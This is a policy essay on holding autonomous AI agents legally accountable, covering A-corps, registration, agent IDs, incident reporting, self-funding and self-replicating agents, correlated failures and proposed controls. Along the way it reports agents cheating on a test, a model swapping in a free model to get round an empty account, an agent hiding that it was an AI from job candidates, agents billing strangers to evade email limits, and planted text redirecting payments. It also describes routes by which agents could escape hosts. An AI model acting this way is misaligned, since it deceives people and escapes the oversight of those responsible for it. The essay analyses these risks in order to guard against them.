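Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose to solve both problems with the Algorithmic Corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Anyone forming one would have to disclose its owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record.

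Each A-corp would have a unique number and a private key. The agent in charge would use the key to sign the A-corp's acts and could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A supplier would check the signature and the limit, much as it would check the shop owner's credential. It wouldn't have to know how many agents were involved or whether the agent it dealt with before still existed. Any act signed with the A-corp's key or permissions would bind the A-corp, even if the agent that signed had exceeded its instructions.

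That solves the problem of thin identification for signed acts, because the number can be traced to the owners. Like shareholders, the owners would normally lose only what they had invested, unless they had directed the wrongdoing or set up the company with too little money.

Thick identification would emerge more slowly. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, and the A-corp would hold both. The agents in charge would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since any others might waste the company's resources or get it sued. A-corps that shared control with the wrong agents would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, so the law could deter them with fines.

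The proposal works best for the packaging contract, because the supplier would refuse an unsigned order and would know whom to sue over a signed one. It would have helped Shambaugh less, because publishing a blog post requires no contract and readers don't ask for a company's signature. An act without a signature doesn't legally count as the A-corp's, so an agent could sign its purchases and leave its attacks unsigned. Investigators might still find the A-corp through the computing power it had bought, but they would again have to rely on bills and subpoenas.

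Fines would also deter an A-corp only if investigators often traced its acts back to it. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 can make $10,000 by cheating a supplier. If it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and losing everything, its expected loss is $5,000, so cheating is profitable. At 30 percent, the expected loss is $15,000, which is more than it would gain. A fine next year may not deter an agent at all if its task ends on Friday.

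The agents in the Hugging Face incident raise a more serious doubt about the proposal's assumption about self-interest. Some of them risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others useful information. A-corps whose agents behaved like this would resemble the twins who are happy when either succeeds. One could commit the fraud, pass the money to another and accept bankruptcy. Courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, but they would first have to recognise that the two companies were working together. The agents in the incident were cheating on a test, not running businesses, so their behaviour is a reason to test the assumption but doesn't refute it.

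### Registration, identity checks and other remedies

| Remedy | What it would add | Cost to privacy | How an unwilling operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before an agent may trade | A link from each agent to a person or company | A register of who uses which agents | Deal with businesses that don't check |
| Identity checks by model providers | A verified customer behind each account | Providers store many innocent people's identity documents | Use a downloadable model or a stolen account |
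| Agent IDs | A number that a website can save with each visit | Websites could combine their records of one person's agent | Remove the number or copy another agent's |
| Incident reporting | Victims learn what the provider already knows | Small, if reports leave out users' names | Use a model whose provider can't see what it does |
| A named human for every AI-run company | Someone who must accept legal papers | That person's name becomes public | Pay a stand-in |

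Blycha and colleagues propose the most ambitious registration scheme. They would register AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company, and allow only registered systems to take part in the economy. They argue that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

Such a rule depends on suppliers, banks and websites turning unregistered agents away. That might work for large contracts, but it would work badly for cheap online purchases, where the seller gains nothing by refusing a customer who has already paid. Arbel and colleagues likewise expect too few people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, and discuss making them compulsory, but either rule would mostly identify people who weren't trying to hide.

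Registration could still help a little against the others. If most honest agents carried a registration number, a supplier would have a reason to ask for payment in advance from an agent without one. But lacking a number would also count against honest people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone whose agent is asking clinics about HIV treatment.

A register could protect the people behind agents by working like car number plates. Anyone could see an agent's number, but only a court could order the release of the name. This is better than a public list, though a hacker or an intrusive government might still get the names. Lawmakers could also exempt agents that only ask questions or pay in advance, since the other side rarely needs to know who they work for.

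Identity checks by model providers would be easier to introduce, because providers already have their customers' account and payment details. OpenAI has asked some business customers for government identification since 2025. But a check when an account opens doesn't show who is using the account a month later. MJ Rathbun's operator used several providers, so each would have known the customer's name but seen only part of the agent's conduct. These checks also don't cover downloadable models.

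Chan and colleagues proposed agent IDs in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An ID would be attached to an agent's actions and could link to information about the agent, such as past incidents. A signed ID on each post would have helped the volunteers searching old wikis far more than a list of odd names. But the operator or provider has to attach the ID, and an agent trying to avoid notice has good reason to leave it off.

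A state could also let AI agents run a company as long as one human agrees to take responsibility for it. This would be cheaper than creating A-corps and would give the packaging supplier a named person to sue. But that person may be a stand-in with no money and no idea what the agents are doing. Limiting how many companies one person can front would help, as would requiring proof that the person can stop the agents.

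Incident reporting would have helped the German wiki most, since OpenAI already had the answer and only needed to share it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. According to Nolan, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived. A report to a regulator also may not reach the owner of the affected site. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that no American transparency law covered these events.

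In September OpenAI promised a voluntary framework for disclosing such incidents. A legal duty would be better, because a company that can choose whether to disclose bad news has a reason to wait. But reporting wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because the provider may not have known that its model had written the attack, and the operator was a private individual with no duty to tell anyone.

### What agent developers disclose

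Most of these remedies also need information from the companies that make agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what these companies publish about 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

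Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them, so the figures measure how much companies disclose, not how safe their agents are. The survey also covers nothing after the end of 2025, before Dots and Muse existed.

It also found that at least 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people or websites by default that they were AI. Six used browser labels and internet addresses that made their visits look like a person's. A supplier that received an order through one of those six might find nothing in its server logs to suggest that the customer was software.

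## Judging the danger when many such agents act at once

The packaging contract would hurt one shop and perhaps one supplier. Deals like it would do severe harm only if a great many agents went wrong together, or if nobody could stop one that had. Nobody seems to have documented either among agents doing ordinary business. The July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, but it was a break-in, not a deal. Hyperdimensional's AI policy essay *on the loose* points out that those agents also kept running on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could switch them off.

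Ordinary deals could together cause much greater harm in at least four ways. An agent might earn enough to cover its own running costs and keep operating after its owner has gone. It might split a harmful job among people who each see only a harmless piece. Thousands of agents on the same model might make the same mistake at once. Agents might also hire other agents until no person could follow what they had agreed. Parts of all four have already happened, but the severe versions are still projections.

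### Agents that outlast their owners

In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain warns about agents that people can set going and forget, so that "whoever got it started might be long gone". A subscription gives the subscriber a regular reason to check on a service and leaves a record of who pays. But someone could buy ten years of computing in advance, as people do with web addresses, and then lose interest. Zittrain compares such agents to space junk, which nobody has to clear up and which makes more junk when it collides.

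An agent left running for years would need money it can spend without its owner, a computer that stays on and a task with no end date. Its owner would have to stop watching it, and the company hosting it would need to have no reason to switch it off. None of this requires very capable AI. If an agent runs once a day and costs 25 cents a day in computing and hosting, $500 will keep it going for about five and a half years, even if it earns nothing. One of Zittrain's examples is a bot with $500 to spend on making somebody miserable online, and it could easily still be running after its owner no longer holds the grudge.

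A more mundane version of the problem already exists inside companies. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) describes recurring jobs that agents set up and nobody deletes, since nobody is responsible for them. Asking users at the start when a job should end helps only a little, because people who have just requested a weekly report expect to keep wanting it and say to leave it running. This is one practitioner's account, but it is plausible, as people forget to cancel free trials in much the same way.

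An AI agent that makes a profit might keep running after a prepaid one would have run out of money and stopped. Andon Labs gives this possibility as its reason for having AI run businesses. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' explanation, the company's vending simulation began as one of a set of tests for dangerous abilities. The company worried most about AI gathering real resources without human help, because an AI with goals its developers never intended could use its earnings to pursue them. Andon Labs also accepts that large numbers of neglected AI businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. It has nevertheless opened its platform to outsiders, with a waiting list that lets it limit their number.

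### What it would take for an agent to pay its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study agents that could support themselves without a human sponsor. Their condition for self-funding, over a period such as a month, is:

expected income ≥ computing + outside tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

For a business, the right-hand side should also include advertising, refunds and bad purchases. Current agents fall well short. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' December trial took in $825.91 and lost $2,742, and Faisal notes that the loss excludes the cost of running the models.

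Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Its five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711. Computing might have added $385 at a dollar an hour for each business, a rate Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap model, but Fable probably costs more. With that added cost, the businesses would have needed about three times their actual revenue to break even. If they had turned clicks into sales as often as a typical human-run business does, their revenue would have been about 2.4 times as high. So an agent that sold as well as people do, ran on cheap computing and wasted a little less on advertising could have covered its costs.

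An agent might not need to be good at business in general to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues argue that one profitable line of work would be enough, or occasional profitable spells if the agent lay dormant in between. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would just pay for a week of continuous running at a dollar an hour. A website could end that income by refusing to pay for mass-produced posts. According to technews, the best models could also run Andon Labs' vending machines at a profit by late 2025, though they had captive customers and people to fill the shelves.

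Money alone wouldn't make an agent hard to stop, because its host could still close its account. To survive that, the agent would have to set up new copies elsewhere faster than hosts removed them, and adapt as the hosts changed their methods. Qu and colleagues accept that no agent yet does all this. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that a population of such copies would have no single off switch, but adds that an agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than one that people release deliberately.

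An ordinary task can give an agent a reason to look for resources, even if it has no survival instinct. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model through an account that had run out of credit. Claude noticed that the scoring covered only its answers, searched the web for a free model and used that instead. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without any human's knowledge. That is a judgement about what they could have done, and such a group would have used a company's computers rather than paying for its own.

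### Work split among people who can't see its purpose

An organiser who wants to hide a harmful job by dividing it must break it into pieces that look ordinary, find and pay somebody to do each one, and combine the results. A fraud might need one person to print letters, another to ring customers about their addresses and a third to collect parcels. Criminals did this long before AI. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a television prank.

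Agents can already hire people. Luna found painters, a muralist and staff for its shop, and Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical tasks. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) compares RentaHuman to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with a bot as the employer.

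None of this evidence shows an agent hiding a harmful purpose from the people it hired. Luna's staff could see they were working in a shop. Qu and colleagues' example of an agent recruiting people to distribute drugs is hypothetical, and they compare it to the plot of a novel.

An agent would make such schemes cheaper to organise. It would also replace the human organiser, whom police can question or offer a deal, so perhaps no person would know the whole plan. The agent's log might contain a fuller record than any criminal would write down, but investigators would have to obtain it before somebody deleted it.

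### The same mistake in thousands of shops

A shared mistake can do serious damage only if many businesses rely on one model, the model has a fault that ordinary testing missed, and something triggers the fault in many places before anyone notices. Suppose 10,000 shops use agents that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance every month of signing something like the packaging contract. If the mistakes are independent, about ten shops sign in a typical month, committing to a total of $324,000. If all the agents fail together, no shop signs in most months, but about once every 83 years all 10,000 sign, committing to a total of $324 million.

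The consequences differ even though the average loss is the same. Suppliers and insurers can absorb ten bad contracts a month. But an insurer that had priced its policies for ten might not survive 10,000, so compulsory insurance would be least dependable in that case.

Real failures would fall between these extremes, because agents running on the same model still read different pages and have different instructions. But sellers can push failures towards the worse extreme. In Microsoft's simulated market, planted text led some models to send all their payments to a cheating business. A real supplier that found a phrase one popular model misreads could put it on every page of its website.

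Using models from several developers should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. In Bottleneck Labs' trial with seven agents, the two that billed strangers used models from different companies and ran separately. Qwen wrote that the invoices were "a legitimate workaround for delivery", and Grok wrote that they got round its email limit. Two agents out of seven are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they show that models from different suppliers can make the same mistake.

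### Chains of deals that nobody follows

Agents can also cause trouble when each one is working as intended. Zittrain recalls a used book that reached about $2.4 million on Amazon because of two sellers' pricing rules. The first seller apparently charged 1 percent less than the second. The second charged about 30 percent more than the first, probably because it didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised the price by nearly 29 percent each round. At that rate, a $20 book passes $2 million after 46 rounds.

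In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, while trading programs reacted to one another. Zittrain notes that investigations reached somewhat uncertain conclusions about the cause. The exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades afterwards, but agents that deal by email have no exchange to do this for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollbacks", tools for undoing an agent's actions, but these can't undo physical work such as printing a shipment of boxes.

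A long chain of deals can form only if agents may hire other agents, divide their budgets among them, and make contracts that take effect without human approval. If the shop owner's agent hires three agents, each of those hires three more, and the hiring runs for four rounds in total, the agents make 120 deals. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take her six hours, and most would be between companies she has never heard of. If one agent near the end of the chain fails to deliver, several above it may break their own contracts as a result, and she may see only that a box is late.

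Short versions have already happened in ClawBank's logo contract and in the assignments that agents passed along during the Hugging Face attack. But according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, there is still little evidence about how agents fail when they run continuously and deal with people and other agents.

Some people see the absence of humans as an advantage. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that own assets, make binding agreements and have identities independent of any human operator. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents to use courts as well as contracts, for example by suing a supplier that fails to deliver data they have bought. The law doesn't yet let software sue, but agents could in principle handle every step from the first order to the lawsuit over it.

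### Whether banks, courts and costs already prevent this

Sceptics can point to many obstacles. Banks want a named customer, websites block bots, and courts can order a host to close an account. Bottleneck Labs' first agent couldn't buy an advertisement from Apple or Meta. Unlike most software, agents also cost money whenever they run, and Hyperdimensional calls this the only limit on their spread built into the technology. Axios adds that running groups of agents is expensive and exhausting for the people who manage them. On present evidence, these obstacles would stop nearly every agent that tried to cover its costs from its own earnings.

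However, an agent needs only one way past them. Nobody has to prove their identity to open a cryptocurrency wallet, and some computing services accept cryptocurrency as payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an agent that can acquire cryptocurrency can in effect acquire resources in general, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange. Costs are also falling. Crime may pay better than honest work, since competition between agents would probably push the price of small online jobs down to little more than the cost of computing.

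Some people don't want their agents to be traceable. Hyperdimensional describes meetings with such people, a few of them wealthy, who intend to release self-funding agents, either as performance art or because they don't believe software can be dangerous. Riedl and Desai note that malicious users can turn to models without safety training if they have the equipment and skill to run them.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out. They are right, but the same is true of nearly every crime, and a few struggling agents might do little harm. Hyperdimensional goes further and calls the agents' arrival inevitable, which the evidence doesn't establish.

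The sceptical case is weakest on shared mistakes and long chains. Banks and identity checks do almost nothing to prevent these, because the agents can belong to honest, solvent customers who passed every check. Profit doesn't help either, because more businesses will rely on the same few models as agents get better at business. These two dangers seem more immediate than the danger of ownerless agents, although they attract less attention.

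### What frontier AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on what the most powerful models might do by themselves. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally.

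A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law covers incidents in which a model evades its developer's or user's control. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt notes that New York's RAISE Act has similar wording about crimes. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

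These laws don't forbid autonomous business, and they place no duties on a shop owner or a host. It would take almost 31,000 packaging contracts to reach $1 billion, and signing a bad contract isn't theft. In California, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, though some kinds of deception against the developer count separately. An agent that kept sending unwanted emails after its owner died probably wouldn't trigger any of these laws.

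### Controls for each danger

| Danger | Most useful control | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent outlasts its owner | Expiry date | Stop the agent after a set time or number of steps unless a person renews it |
| An agent pays its own bills | Duties on hosts and payment firms | Require them to confirm regularly that a reachable person answers for the account |
| An agent splits up a harmful job | Duties on hiring sites and payment firms | Make them compare all the jobs one customer posts, and tell workers who the client is |
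| Many agents make the same mistake | Provider's power to pause a model version | Stop every copy from signing while the provider fixes the fault |
| Agents hire agents out of sight | Limit on the length of a chain | Require human approval before the chain goes any further |
| Nobody answers for an agent | Legal power to stop it | Let a court or regulator order its host to suspend it and its bank to freeze its money |

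Zittrain bases his version of an expiry date on how the internet handles data packets. Each packet carries a limit on how many times machines may pass it on, and a machine discards any packet that has reached its limit. He suggests that agents should likewise pause after a certain number of steps until a person restarts them. If the limit were visible, a website's operator might reasonably question why an agent had permission for a million steps.

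Each agent could pass the same count to the next agent it hires. If the shop owner allowed only two rounds of hiring, the 120 deals would fall to 12, which she could review in 36 minutes. The software should set an expiry date by default, since people are bad at choosing one in advance, and ask the owner whether to renew when that date arrives. Some owners would renew without thinking, but an agent would expire if its owner had died or forgotten about it.

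Hosts and payment firms are best placed to notice an agent without an owner, because it has to keep paying them. Hyperdimensional argues that nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing anonymously, but that people should remain free to speak anonymously online. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents new machines. These checks would catch few of the cheapest agents, because one that costs 25 cents a day looks like any other small customer.

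A power to stop ownerless agents is more controversial. Hyperdimensional opposes banning them completely because a ban would shut lawful agents out of honest work and push them towards crime, as the author thinks prohibition did to the drug trade. The essay would give each agent a permanent identifier and freeze the assets only of those that break the law. The argument against a ban makes some sense for agents that respond to incentives, but suspending a forgotten purchasing agent would not push it towards crime.

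A reasonable compromise would be to suspend an agent if nobody answers for it within, say, 14 days of a notice, and to let anyone willing to take responsibility apply to restart it. Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law already has ways to give abandoned things a new owner when nobody can trace the old one. The host should keep the agent's log, and the agent's frozen money could go to customers still waiting for their orders. Qu and colleagues would also keep people liable for the agent's debts if they helped launch it or profited from it, even after they abandon it.
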